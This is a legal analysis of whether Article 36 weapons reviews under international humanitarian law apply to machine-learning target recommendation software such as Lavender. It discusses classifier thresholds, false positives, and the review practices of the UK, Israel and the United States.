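# Can existing weapons review law evaluate machine-learning target recommendation systems?

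## What is a weapons review, and what is a target recommendation system?

A weapons review is a state's own legal assessment of a new weapon, means or method of warfare, which government lawyers carry out before the armed forces use it in combat and ideally before the government pays for it. The lawyers mostly apply international humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of war, which governs conduct in armed conflict. A target recommendation system is software that proposes particular people or objects for attack and leaves the decision to a person. It is one type of decision-support system, software that informs, predicts or recommends without deciding. Older systems of this kind followed rules that experts wrote by hand, but recent ones use machine learning, in which the software derives its own rules from examples.

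Weapons reviews are much older than target recommendation software. In *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) traces the idea to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states renounced small explosive projectiles and undertook to return to the subject as science improved their armaments. Sweden and the United States set up formal review procedures in 1974. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, requires every state that joins it to conduct reviews. More than 170 states have joined, according to Russell Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026).

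### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds the state. The Protocol does not define the key terms. A means of warfare is commonly defined as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability, and a method of warfare as the way forces use weapons or means in hostilities.

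The phrase "in some or all circumstances" means the reviewer must do more than approve or reject a weapon. Some weapons, such as poison, the ICRC's example, are unlawful however they are used, and the state must keep them out of its arsenal. Others are lawful in some uses and unlawful in others, so the state may keep them but must restrict how its forces use them.

The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol limits the review to a weapon's "normal or expected use", and the state need not foresee every possible abuse. A rifle, for example, does not fail its review just because somebody could shoot a prisoner with it. If "some circumstances" were read literally, almost every weapon would fail, because a soldier can misuse almost any of them.

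Expected use is still a broad concept. The ICRC includes how doctrine, tactics, rules of engagement and operating procedures direct soldiers to use the weapon, so a reviewer has to read the manual as well as the technical specification. Under that interpretation, the review covers any procedure that sets out how an analyst must check a computer's recommendation before a strike.

### The steps of a review

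The ICRC's 2006 guide remains the usual manual for weapons reviews. *Keeping up with conflict*, published in The Strategist in July 2019, reported that the ICRC was working on an update, but no new edition seems to have replaced the guide. The ICRC's April 2021 factsheet, *Legal Review of New Weapons*, still refers readers to the 2006 text, and Buchan still relies on it in 2026. The guide predates current machine learning, so lawyers apply it to such software by analogy.

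Reviewers first check whether an item is a new weapon, means or method of warfare, because the duty to review applies only to those. Equipment counts as new if it is new to the buyer, even if it has long been on the market, or if a modification changes how it functions. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets falls into any of the three categories.

If the duty applies, the reviewer looks for a specific prohibition. Treaties ban or restrict many particular weapons, including chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and bullets that expand in the body. None of these treaties deals with target recommendation software, so this step is short for such systems.

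The reviewer then turns to the general prohibitions, which apply to every weapon. States may not use weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, or weapons intended or expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. They also may not use weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Where no rule covers the case, the ICRC says the reviewer should consider the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience", known as the Martens clause. Buchan doubts that this is a separate test because he finds too little support for it in state practice. He treats the clause as an aid to interpreting the other rules.

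In the last step, the reviewer decides whether to approve the weapon outright, reject it, ask for design changes, or approve it with restrictions that go into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon. The rule against unnecessary suffering protects people and does not apply to empty structures, so he argues that the reviewer should allow the weapon's use against buildings and unoccupied vehicles but forbid it against personnel.

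The ICRC's list of the evidence a review needs includes the weapon's technical description, the accuracy and reliability of its targeting mechanism, the area it covers, the size of the wounds it causes and the likely death rate among the wounded. The ICRC recommends that reviewers have the power to order tests. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review and may not rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another government's approval. The ICRC also calls for a new review if new evidence about the weapon's performance emerges after the purchase.

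Commentators disagree about how often a system should be reviewed again. Buchan thinks a state must repeat the review when the system changes materially or when the state's obligations under international law change, but he rejects the view that AI-enabled systems need continuous review throughout their lives. An article in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series*, a series on autonomous weapons, proposes adding a monitoring stage that lasts as long as the weapon is in use in armed conflict.

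### Three rules for each attack

Most of the law that protects civilians from attack comes down to three rules.

- **Distinction:** attackers may direct attacks only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** nobody may launch an attack if the incidental civilian harm to expect from it would be excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage.
- **Precautions in attack:** those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify their targets and to avoid or minimise civilian harm.

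A commander applies these rules to one attack at a time, using the facts available. Buchan gives the example of a soldier who hears rustling in a wood and fires blindly into it, which is probably an indiscriminate attack. If she is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence reports of an ambush planned from that wood, it probably is not, even though the rifle and the noise are the same. Proportionality also depends on the circumstances of each attack. If a warehouse is empty at night and full of people at noon, dropping the same bomb on it requires a separate judgement for each time.

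A reviewer in a ministry, working perhaps years before a weapon is used, does not know the circumstances of a particular attack. The reviewer does know the weapon's characteristics, so reviews have traditionally concentrated on effects built into the weapon itself. For example, a bullet designed to flatten in the body will do so in any country. Reviewers can also assess a weapon's design against one part of the rule on distinction, the ban on weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. A rocket that its crew can aim at nothing smaller than a city fails that test, while a rifle passes easily because a soldier can aim it at a specific target, regardless of how many civilians people have shot with rifles.

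The ICRC accepts that commanders normally apply these rules case by case, but considers them relevant to a review when the weapon's characteristics, expected use and foreseeable effects allow a judgement in advance. Its example is a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which forces could hardly use lawfully against a target among a concentration of civilians. The reviewer should approve it with a condition attached. Buchan extends the idea to an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which the vehicle can comply with the rule of distinction.

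### Where software enters the targeting cycle

Armed forces choose and attack targets through a routine called the targeting cycle. Doctrines differ in how they cut it up. Dorsey, Bo and colleagues, in a submission to the United Nations, count six phases. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several published doctrines into four:

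1. Commanders set the overall goals.
2. Staff identify targets, compile target lists and choose the means of attack.
3. Forces carry out the mission: they find the person or object and attack.
4. Analysts assess what the attack achieved.

In practice the phases overlap and staff go back and forth between them.

Decision-support software can be used in any of the four phases, though Blanchard and Bruun consider its use for setting goals more aspirational than real. It is used mainly in the second phase, where a program can search large datasets for people whose habits resemble those of known suspects and nominate them as targets. Israel's Lavender system, according to press reports, worked roughly this way in Gaza. Other programs suggest a munition or help estimate civilian harm. In the third phase, software can track a target's phone and alert an operator when the target reaches a given place.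 In the fourth, it can help assess the damage.

An autonomous weapon works only in the third phase, where it selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. If it mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something intervenes. A target recommendation system that makes the same mistake harms nobody until a person acts on the recommendation. In a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC insisted that such tools must support human decision-making and neither hinder nor replace it.

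Which of the two kinds a system belongs to can depend on its mode. In the American Patriot missile system's manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, and an operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target independently. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that what a system is depends partly on its configuration, its rules of engagement and the command arrangements around it. They also worry that when recommendations enter early in the cycle, it may later be hard to reconstruct how a decision to use force was made.

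### From data to a list of targets

Suppose an army wants to find the members of an armed group in a city. Analysts start with people they believe are members and others they believe are civilians, and collect data on each person, such as whom he calls, where he sleeps and how often he changes his phone. A training procedure then searches for a formula that gives high scores to the people labelled as members and low scores to the rest. The resulting formula, called a classifier, takes a new person's records and returns a score, often between 0 and 1.

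That score measures how closely a person's data resemble the data of people whom the analysts labelled as members. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of membership only if the developers have checked that about nine in ten people with that score are in fact members. The score also does not settle the person's legal status. If the analysts' examples of members included people who only worked in the group's civil administration, whom IHL protects as civilians, the classifier will tend to give similar civilians high scores too.

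To turn scores into a list, somebody has to choose a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a recommended target. Any threshold will misclassify some people because the scores of members and civilians overlap. For example, a courier for the armed group and a delivery driver may leave similar records of calls and journeys. A false positive is a civilian or civilian object that the system wrongly flags as a military target. A missed target is a real member who scores too low to make the list.

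Lowering the threshold identifies more members but also puts more civilians on the list, and raising it does the reverse. Better data may reduce the overlap between the two groups, but moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. Missing a member may seriously harm an army but breaks none of the three rules, whereas listing a civilian can lead to an attack on someone the rules protect. An army running short of targets still has a reason to lower the threshold.

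The precision of such a list is the share of flagged targets that are correct. The base rate is the share of the screened population that belongs to the target class, here the share of people in the city who are members of the armed group. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. When members are rare, the system screens far more civilians than members, so even a small chance of wrongly flagging each civilian can make civilians a large part of the list. A claim of high "accuracy" alone is also worth little, because when members are rare enough, a program that flagged nobody would be right about nearly everyone it screened.

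It also follows that the same classifier, with the same threshold, can produce a fairly accurate list around a military camp and an inaccurate one in a residential district, because the people it screens are different.

### Why the two fit badly

A reviewer can approve a bomb in advance because its blast, measured on a test range, will be much the same in the next war. A target recommendation system's good test results hold only for a similar population, at the threshold the testers used, with data of the same quality. People under bombardment leave their homes, share phones and change their routines, so records that once distinguished fighters from civilians may no longer do so. Buchan adds that developers often cannot explain why a neural network, the kind of model behind much modern machine learning, behaves as it does. Good test results may then be "more luck than judgement", with no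 sound basis for expecting similar results elsewhere.

A false positive does harm only if somebody accepts it, so the number of civilians who die also depends on how well the staff using the list check each name, how long they have to do so and whether they feel free to reject it. Blanchard and Bruun similarly say that the risk of unintended harm from decision-support systems in general varies with the environment, the system's connections to other equipment and the arrangements for authorising its use.

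Article 36 reviews can consider all of this, since they have always examined a weapon's expected use. But a lawyer can describe the expected use of a bomb in a few lines, while the description for this software would have to cover the population to be screened, the data, the threshold and the checking procedure. If an approval doesn't specify these, a commander learns little from it about how many civilians to expect on the list. Specifying them means reviewing an intelligence unit's working practices as much as the software, and the unit can change those practices within hours.

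## Does the duty to review cover software that only recommends targets?

If target recommendation software is not a weapon, means or method of warfare, a state can put it into service without a review. No government lawyer then has to ask about its threshold or how analysts check its output.

Klaudia Klonowska, who researched military decision-support software at the Asser Institute, believes the treaty's drafters deliberately left these terms undefined so that a state could not escape the duty to review by inventing a tool that fell outside the definitions.

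Lawyers agree on the core meaning of "weapon": an instrument for conducting attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Buchan reports that some states count cyber operations as attacks if they stop a network from working or delete its data, so for those states, software that does either is a weapon and needs a review. A target recommendation system is harder to classify as a weapon because its output is a name or an address, which does not injure anyone or damage anything.

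### As part of a weapon system

Software that is not itself a weapon may still be part of one. States generally take "weapon" to include weapon systems, and Denmark's military manual also includes delivery systems, but it is difficult to decide which components belong to the system.

In a 2017 working paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the Netherlands and Switzerland proposed that the duty to review a component depends on whether it is an "integral element" of the weapon. If a state buys a targeting sensor and installs it as part of a missile system, the lawyers reviewing the missile must consider the sensor too. Buchan, who quotes the paper, applies the test to Iron Dome, the Israeli air defence system, which detects incoming rockets, predicts where they will land, decides whether to intercept them and adjusts the interceptor's course. He treats all of it as one weapon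 system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying the target to engaging it.

A target recommendation system usually has no such chain. Its list of targets goes to an analyst, then to a more senior officer, then to planners who choose an aircraft and a bomb, perhaps days later. The same list may serve a drone squadron, an artillery battery and a team sent to make arrests. The software is hardly an integral element of any of their weapons, since they all work without it.

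Connecting the software to a particular weapon changes the answer. Blanchard and Bruun mention experimental programmes in which decision-support software feeds a real-time fire-control system and cues a weapon for its human user. The scoring code may be the same as before, but under the Dutch and Swiss test it now looks like a component. The fact that a person still has to fire makes little difference, since lawyers also review the sensors of many missiles that people fire.

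A 1979 US Army regulation drew the boundary much more narrowly. It defined a weapon system as the weapon and the components it needs to operate, but only those with a "direct injuring or damaging effect on individuals or property". Its examples were munitions such as projectiles, mines and explosives. The definition excludes a missile's targeting sensor and target recommendation software, however closely connected to a weapon, because neither directly causes injury or damage.

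The U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019) has replaced that regulation, so the 1979 wording is best read as an example of how narrow a definition can be. The boundary still matters in the United States, which has not joined the Protocol and reviews weapons as a matter of policy. In a reply to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the U.S. Department of Defense cited a directive that requires legal review of "weapons or weapons systems". Buchan concludes that the United States does not review means and methods more generally. If so, American lawyers need to review the software only when it counts as part of a weapon system.

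### As a means of warfare

Parties to the Protocol must also review means of warfare, but the older commentary barely distinguishes that term from "weapon". Lawyers used to read "means" and "methods" together as referring to a weapon's design and its expected use. On that reading, equipment must be a weapon to count as a means of warfare.

In a 2003 article, Justin McClelland, an officer who carried out legal reviews for the British armed forces, distinguished the terms. His definition of a means of warfare, which is the common one, depends on whether the equipment has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force" it belongs to. Klonowska gives mine clearance vehicles as an example of equipment this definition covers.

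The example shows that equipment can have a "direct" impact on offensive capability without causing the harm itself, even when human decisions come between the equipment and the harm. A mine clearance vehicle only opens a lane through a minefield. Other people then have to decide to drive through it and fight on the far side. Software that gives an air force more targets than its analysts could find by hand seems to qualify at least as easily as the vehicle.

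Buchan reaches the same result for three systems that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected fighters, Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. He considers all three to be means of warfare because they help operators identify enemy forces and structures, and he does not think it matters that people make the final decision. He excludes software that maps terrain or helps aircraft and ships navigate.

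Buchan's conclusion about the three systems is easier to accept than his reason for excluding the rest. He relies on a 2017 SIPRI report by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen, who would review a surveillance system if it "collects and processes information used in the targeting process". Terrain data is often used in that process, for instance when planners need to know whether a missile will clear a ridge. Navigation software gets a bomber to its target, which arguably affects offensive capability more directly than a list of targets does. Read literally, both McClelland's definition and the SIPRI wording could cover the tools Buchan excludes. In practice, he asks whether the software helps people decide who or what is a target, which is a sensible test but a narrower one than either definition sets.

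McClelland's definition is also one lawyer's proposal, though others often repeat it. The Netherlands and Switzerland wrote in 2017 that what counts as a means of warfare, apart from weapons, was "up for debate". A state that keeps to the older reading disagrees with McClelland and Buchan but does not contradict the text of the treaty.

### As a method of warfare

Even if the software is not a means of warfare, the way forces use it may be a method. In her chapter *Article 36* (2022), Klonowska makes the fullest argument that Article 36 covers decision-support software. As Buchan reads her, she implies that such software can be a means of warfare, but concludes that amounting to at least a method is enough for the purposes of a review.

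She starts from the effect of software on how people fight. She describes operators, commanders and software as "co-producing" hostilities, because the people could not achieve the same outcome without the software. Suppose an army used to pick a few dozen targets from informants' reports and now works down a ranked list of thousands. It has the same aircraft and bombs but uses them differently.

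Klonowska does not want lawyers to review everything with some influence on a war. She derives four criteria from the ways in which states have understood the treaty's terms, and a state must review an item that meets all of them:

1. It poses a challenge to the application of IHL.
2. It is integral to military decision-making.
3. It has a significant impact on military operations.
4. It contributes to critical offensive capabilities.

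In a post for the ICRC's law and policy blog, Klonowska uses slightly different criteria and applies them to particular tools. Under these criteria, the duty covers target recognition software because it interprets images and gives the viewer something to act on. It doesn't cover passive espionage or a camera feed that only displays what the camera records. She also imagines facial recognition software that misidentifies some women. An army might run it alongside operations while the software improves, but she would want a review before it became an integral part of targeting decisions. She proposes calling the process a review of "technologies of warfare" instead of a "weapons review".

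Her first criterion, whether a tool poses a challenge to IHL, is the weakest. Somebody has to do much of the work of a review to apply it, because they must examine how forces would use the tool and which rules they might break. A ministry that wanted to avoid that work could declare that it saw no challenge.

The Netherlands and Switzerland limit "method" to the "structural" use of weapons, excluding the specific tactics, techniques and procedures of soldiers in the field. Buchan follows them and gives high-altitude bombing and drone swarm attacks as examples of methods. If a whole air force routinely takes its targets from a machine-ranked list, that practice seems structural enough to count as a method. An analyst who runs an occasional query has not created one. A battalion that develops its own way of using a scoring tool falls between these cases, and its government could plausibly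 call the result a technique rather than a method.

The choice of term also affects where the review starts. The reviewer starts with the product if the software is a means of warfare, but with the army's practice if its use is a method: whom the army scores, where it sets the threshold and what staff do with a name once they have it. If the use is what gets reviewed, two armies with identical software may need quite different reviews, and an army that uses it only to plan food deliveries may need none.

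Klonowska's doctoral thesis, *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War* (2026), treats the lawfulness of decision-support systems mainly through the rules on attacks, and considers when a commander can reasonably rely on their output. It has no chapter on Article 36, but her interviews with American and Dutch military practitioners complicate her earlier argument about scope. She found that developers constantly modify and retrain these systems, and that software engineers sometimes do so at the front. She told the University of Amsterdam (2026) in an interview that a small change to the code can have big consequences.

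The four criteria work best for an item with a settled function and a known use. If engineers can change both in the field, a tool that did not require review when the ministry bought it may later require it. This is a reason to prefer "method" as the category, since lawyers can review a new practice even when the ministry has not bought a new product.

### What the ICRC requires and what it recommends

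In its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the ICRC classes AI built into weapons as "means" and AI that influences how forces use weapons as "method", and holds that the duty to review applies to both. This is closer to the older way of pairing the two terms than to McClelland's. Buchan would call Lavender a means and the ICRC would presumably call it a method, but both would require a legal review.

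According to an annex, states must review a decision-support system if it forms part of a weapon system, or part of the process by which they expect to use one. They should consider reviewing all other AI decision-support systems involved in decisions to use force or detain people, "at a minimum as a matter of policy or good practice". If an air force's standing procedure is to draw targets from a recommendation system, that system is part of the process by which it expects to use its bombs, so the review is compulsory. If an analyst only consults a tool occasionally, the recommendation to consider a review probably applies instead.

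The ICRC also wants the compulsory reviews to go beyond the code and consider how people behave when they use the system. This includes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

The submission is less clear than the annex suggests. Its main text applies the duty to systems that "influence how weapon systems are used", but the next sentence uses only "should" for systems that "affect the employment of weapon systems". The two descriptions seem to cover the same software. A government could cite the second sentence to argue that the whole passage is advice, and the ICRC's interpretation does not bind states in any case.

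Two months later, Blanchard and Bruun wrote for SIPRI that autonomous weapons are clearly subject to review, but that it is less clear how far the duty covers decision-support systems, especially sub-components such as critical software. They cite the ICRC's view as an argument and conclude that states and experts have yet to address the issue systematically. Buchan has since offered an answer that is useful to a government lawyer but, as a scholar's view, does not settle the question between states.

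### Where the duty would stop

The main practical objection to broad coverage is that almost everything in a headquarters shapes attacks. Officers write strike orders in a word processor, keep target lists in spreadsheets, study maps, read weather forecasts and search databases of informants' reports. Removing any one of these would change or prevent some attacks. If that were enough to require a review, government lawyers would have to review the spreadsheet program, leaving them less time to review missiles. The wording of Article 36 also supports the objection, because the drafters listed weapons, means and methods of warfare when they could have written "military equipment".

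Another objection is that a reviewer would find no legal violation in the software. Many of the prohibitions reviewers apply concern physical effects, such as poisoning or unnecessary suffering, and a list of names has no physical effects. The rules on choosing targets bind the people who plan and decide on attacks, and the ICRC emphasises that the humans using a system are responsible for complying with the law. So an opponent can argue that the legality of using the list always depends on what the officer does with it.

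That is also true of a rifle, and a new rifle needs a review. Article 36 concerns use that would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". For a target list, one such circumstance is a force attacking the people on it without taking feasible steps to verify that they are lawful targets. A reviewer can identify that use in advance and forbid it. The objection about office software is harder to answer, because answering it requires a principle that distinguishes Lavender from a spreadsheet.

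Damian Copeland, an Australian legal scholar, offers the most promising answer. Under his functional approach, which he developed for autonomous weapons, the reviewer identifies which of a system's functions the law regulates, whatever the system is called. The approach extends naturally to recommendation software because international humanitarian law (IHL) regulates particular tasks in an attack, such as verifying that the target is a military objective, estimating incidental civilian harm and choosing a weapon that will reduce it. If software carries out all or part of such a task, that function needs a review. A word processor would not need one because it performs no task that IHL regulates.

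This supplies the justification that Buchan's distinction lacks. The duty to review usually doesn't cover navigation software, because the law of targeting does not regulate finding the way to an area. It does cover Lavender, which does part of the work of deciding whether a person is a lawful target. Buchan cites an article by Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders to support his conclusion about the Israeli systems.

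The approach also covers tools whose labels don't suggest a need for review. An ordinary street map needs no review, but suppose the supplier adds a layer that marks hospitals and schools, and staff rely on it to check whether a building is protected. If the layer omits a clinic, somebody may approve an attack on the clinic. The layer needs a review because it contributes to verification, even if the supplier sells it as a map.

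Some tools are hard to classify. If a search program returns every report that mentions a certain man, the analyst still has to judge whether he is a fighter. If it shows only the five top-ranked reports, the ranking determines which evidence she sees. Klonowska considers whether software filters or interprets information before a person receives it. That test would cover the ranking, but also nearly every modern search engine. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, takes further criteria from reviews of cyber weapons for identifying the AI tools that deserve scrutiny. Some cases will remain borderline under any of these tests, and a ministry could reasonably give them a short review instead of a full one.

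Even under Copeland's approach, a system must still count as a weapon, means or method of warfare, because Article 36 does not mention functions. The approach helps a state decide which equipment to review if that state already accepts that equipment other than weapons can be a means of warfare, or that its use can be a method. Any sensible line such a state drew would clearly include target recommendation systems. A state that equates means with weapons can reject the approach along with McClelland's definition.

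### A data platform with a scoring module

Suppose the defence ministry of a treaty party buys a general data platform that holds data on fuel stocks, repair records, drone video and intelligence reports. Staff can search all of it and map the results. Most users work in logistics, but an intelligence unit also has access. Two years later, the supplier adds a module that scores people in the records by how closely they resemble known members of an armed group. The intelligence unit receives the highest scorers as proposed targets.

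The ministry probably has no duty to review the platform when it buys it. The platform is not part of a weapon, and keeping records is not a way of using one. Better fuel records may help an offensive, but if that counted as a "direct" impact, the word would exclude very little. Only the 2017 SIPRI wording makes the answer less clear, because the platform processes information used in targeting once the intelligence unit starts to search it. Under the functional approach, no review is required even then, because the analysts do all the legally regulated work themselves.

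After the supplier adds the module, the readings diverge.

| Reading of Article 36 | Is a review due? | What reviewers would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon system, in the 1979 US Army sense | No | The bombs and missiles only |
| Weapon system, in the Dutch and Swiss sense | Only if the module becomes integral to a particular weapon | The module, as a component of that weapon |
| Means of warfare, as Buchan uses the term | Yes | The module and what it contributes to targeting |
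| Method of warfare, following Klonowska | Yes, if its use becomes an established practice | How the army selects and attacks people from the list |
| Means of warfare as another word for weapons | No | The bombs and missiles only |

If the module is a means of warfare, the ministry's weapons reviewers have to examine both the module and the parts of the platform that match records and pass them to it. If the platform has merged the records of two men with the same name, the module scores a combination of the two, and a civilian may end up on the list because of an error in software that the ministry bought for logistics. The reviewers can ignore the fuel stocks, but finding the parts they need to examine may be difficult. Klonowska uses the US Navy's Task Force 59 to show that a dashboard that looks like one product can combine the systems of many private companies.

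If using the module is a method of warfare, the reviewers need the instructions of the headquarters that decides how the army will use the list. Article 36 does not specify who carries out the review. Buchan thinks even a battlefield commander could do it with legal advisers, but warns that for AI systems they may lack the technical knowledge or have no experts to consult. For this module, the ministry would probably have to send its specialists to the headquarters or give them the headquarters' procedures.

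Treating the practice as a method also covers a case in which the supplier never adds a module. An analyst could save a search on the original platform for everyone who called a certain number and slept at three or more addresses in a month, and the unit could start treating the results as targets. The army would then be selecting people for attack by formula, even though the ministry had bought nothing new and the supplier had changed no code. If the army adopted the practice widely enough, it would have a new method of warfare to review.

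A state that combined the narrowest readings would not have to review any of this. Its lawyers would limit weapon systems to components that injure or damage, treat "means" as another word for weapons, and call the use of the list a tactic. They would have approved the bombs years earlier. The state would have acquired the platform as office software and the module as an upgrade, so no reviewer would have asked how often the module gives a civilian a high score. This would go against the ICRC's view of the state's obligations, but the state could find some support for each reading in older commentary or in another state's definitions.

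## Which states review new weapons, and do they review decision-support software?

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, which requires them to review new weapons, but most seem not to do so. Patrick Griffiths wrote in The Strategist in 2019 that he knew of fewer than 20 countries that conduct reviews, and Buchan still uses that figure in 2026. The count presumably includes the United States and Israel, which review weapons but have not joined the Protocol. If so, at most about one party in ten is known to conduct reviews.

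The real number of states that review new weapons could be higher, because Article 36 does not require states to set up a standing committee or publish anything. Buchan accepts that a temporary committee or a single official can do the work, so a small defence ministry that asks one lawyer about each purchase might comply without outsiders knowing. The number is unlikely to be much higher, though. Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI wrote in 2015 that the vast majority of states had no review procedure. That same year, Britain held what it called the first international forum on weapons reviews, with fourteen states as the main participants.

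Most parties do not review new weapons at all, so the argument over whether software is a means or a method of warfare has no practical effect for them. If one of these states buys a target recommendation system, its forces can start using it without a lawyer having reviewed it.

### Whether custom binds states outside the treaty

The United States and Israel are the most important states outside the Protocol for this subject, since both have used AI in targeting on a large scale. A treaty does not bind a state that has not joined it, but customary international law can. A customary rule arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it (*opinio juris*).

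A rule of customary law is hard to prove when nearly every state has joined the treaty. A party that reviews its weapons may be doing so only because the treaty requires it, so the practice doesn't show what the party thinks the law would require without the treaty. Few states remain outside the treaty to provide better evidence. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox, after the American jurist Richard Baxter.

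International courts have sometimes avoided the paradox by treating a treaty's very wide and representative membership as evidence of custom in itself. The argument is stronger if the same rule appears in successive treaties. Buchan considers whether Article 36 qualifies, given its 170 parties and the precedent of the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. The Declaration is a weaker precedent than it sounds, because its parties undertook to come to an understanding with one another about future improvements in armaments, which is closer to a promise to negotiate than to a duty on each government to examine its own weapons.

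Buchan finds two further problems. Most of the parties probably don't conduct reviews, so the number of parties is weak evidence of what states do. The behaviour of non-parties also deserves particular weight, and it does not support a customary duty. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". In 2016 an Israeli diplomat called legal reviews "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but she noted that Article 36 does not bind Israel and did not describe reviews as a customary duty. Both countries review weapons without believing that the law requires it, and on this evidence the case for custom is weak.

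Another argument avoids the problem because it rests on the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which both countries have joined. Common Article 1 obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions, and customary law extends this obligation to IHL generally. The ICRC said in 2019 that a requirement to review new weapons follows from this obligation. Buchan partly agrees. He argues that a state that has to ensure respect for IHL must keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield, and that it cannot do so without checking weapons before its forces use them.

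The resulting duty is narrower than Article 36 in two ways. It applies only before a weapon goes into use, whereas Article 36 applies from the study and development stages onwards. It also requires the reviewer to consider only IHL, whereas Article 36 covers every rule of international law that binds the state. For target recommendation software, the difference in timing matters more than the difference in the range of law, because the rules most at risk, those on distinction and precautions, belong to IHL. By the time a system is ready for use, the ministry has paid for it and trained its analysts on it, so a different threshold or a slower checking procedure is expensive to introduce if a lawyer asks for one.

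Common Article 1 doesn't mention weapons, means or methods, so a lawyer could argue that it requires a state to examine any tool likely to lead its forces into breaking the law, including decision-support software. But the article doesn't mention reviews either. A government could reply that it ensures respect for IHL by training its officers and giving them legal advisers, and the article's wording doesn't contradict this.

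### The United Kingdom

Britain is a party to the Protocol and has published an unusually detailed account of its procedure. The Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) lists equipment that counts as a means or method of warfare and requires review, including weapon sights, lasers that mark targets, equipment for finding targets, and "software used for processing target data".

That phrase, read naturally, covers target recommendation software, since a program that scores people by their phone records and passes the highest scorers to an intelligence unit is processing target data. It could also be read more narrowly. The other items on the list mostly help a crew aim a weapon at something already chosen, so the ministry may have had fire-control software in mind in 2016. But the ministry describes the list as not exhaustive and says that its lawyers give advice in cases of doubt.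 It also says that a novel use of existing equipment may need a review, which could cover an analyst who starts using a saved search on an ordinary data platform to find targets.

Serving military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out the reviews. The centre is a ministry think tank outside the chains of command of the Navy, Army and Air Force. Its legal branch had one lawyer from each service, who normally served there for three years. The lawyers review equipment when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits fully to buying a particular product, and when the finished equipment enters service. One lawyer follows the project and drafts the advice. The procurement team then checks whether the lawyer has understood the technology, and a second lawyer also signs the advice.

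When the lawyers decide that an item needs no review, they record the decision in a "non-review". The ministry's examples are a new tactical radio and a piece of navigation equipment, and Buchan draws the line in roughly the same place. Even then, the lawyers consider whether the item changes the performance of a platform or related system enough for that system to need a fresh review. In a country that works this way, there should at least be a document on file for a target recommendation system, even if a lawyer concluded that Article 36 did not apply to it.

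This procedure would be hard to apply to software that keeps changing. The UK Ministry of Defence promises a further review after any change in a system's use or capability. If a supplier retrained a scoring model every month and each version behaved differently, a branch of three lawyers could have to do twelve reviews a year for one product. The third review point is also meant for finished equipment, and this software may never be finished. In urgent cases, where forces develop or alter weapons in response to battlefield events, the lawyers can give their advice orally and write it up later. Software that engineers modify at the front would probably often go through this quicker route, which leaves less time to test it on local data.

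The Dutch, Swiss and Danish positions described earlier focus more on the weapon itself, and none is as explicit about targeting software as the British list.

### Israel

In a 2016 statement, Israel committed to reviewing "new weapons" as a matter of good practice. The statement leaves open whether the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) treat Lavender or Gospel as weapons.

The IDF publicly defends its software by pointing to checks during targeting rather than to weapons review. An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, sets out the IDF's position that standing procedures confine the AI systems to gathering intelligence early in a target's "life cycle". Later in the process, other staff corroborate the intelligence, and legal advisers check both the facts and whether an attack would be lawful. The article also presents legal review of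 weapons, means and methods as a main tool for dealing with military AI in future.

If the IDF follows these procedures, they are a serious precaution, but they do not replace a weapons review. A legal adviser who examines a proposed attack sees the evidence about one person and can ask whether it is good enough, but she cannot tell from one file how often the software flags civilians, whether its precision has fallen since people fled the district, or whether her colleagues reject any of its proposals. Those questions concern the whole list, and somebody has to ask them before the software starts recommending targets.

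The argument from the early phase can also be made for or against a review. A government lawyer could say that software confined to intelligence is too far from the attack to be a means of warfare, and so needs no review. The ICRC's 2025 submission supports the opposite conclusion, because a standing procedure that turns the software's proposals into targets is part of how the state expects to use its weapons.

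### The United States

Lawyers in the American armed services review new weapons under rules such as the Army's 2019 regulation. American policy covers only weapons and weapon systems, so they need to review target recommendation software only if the government classifies it as part of a weapon system.

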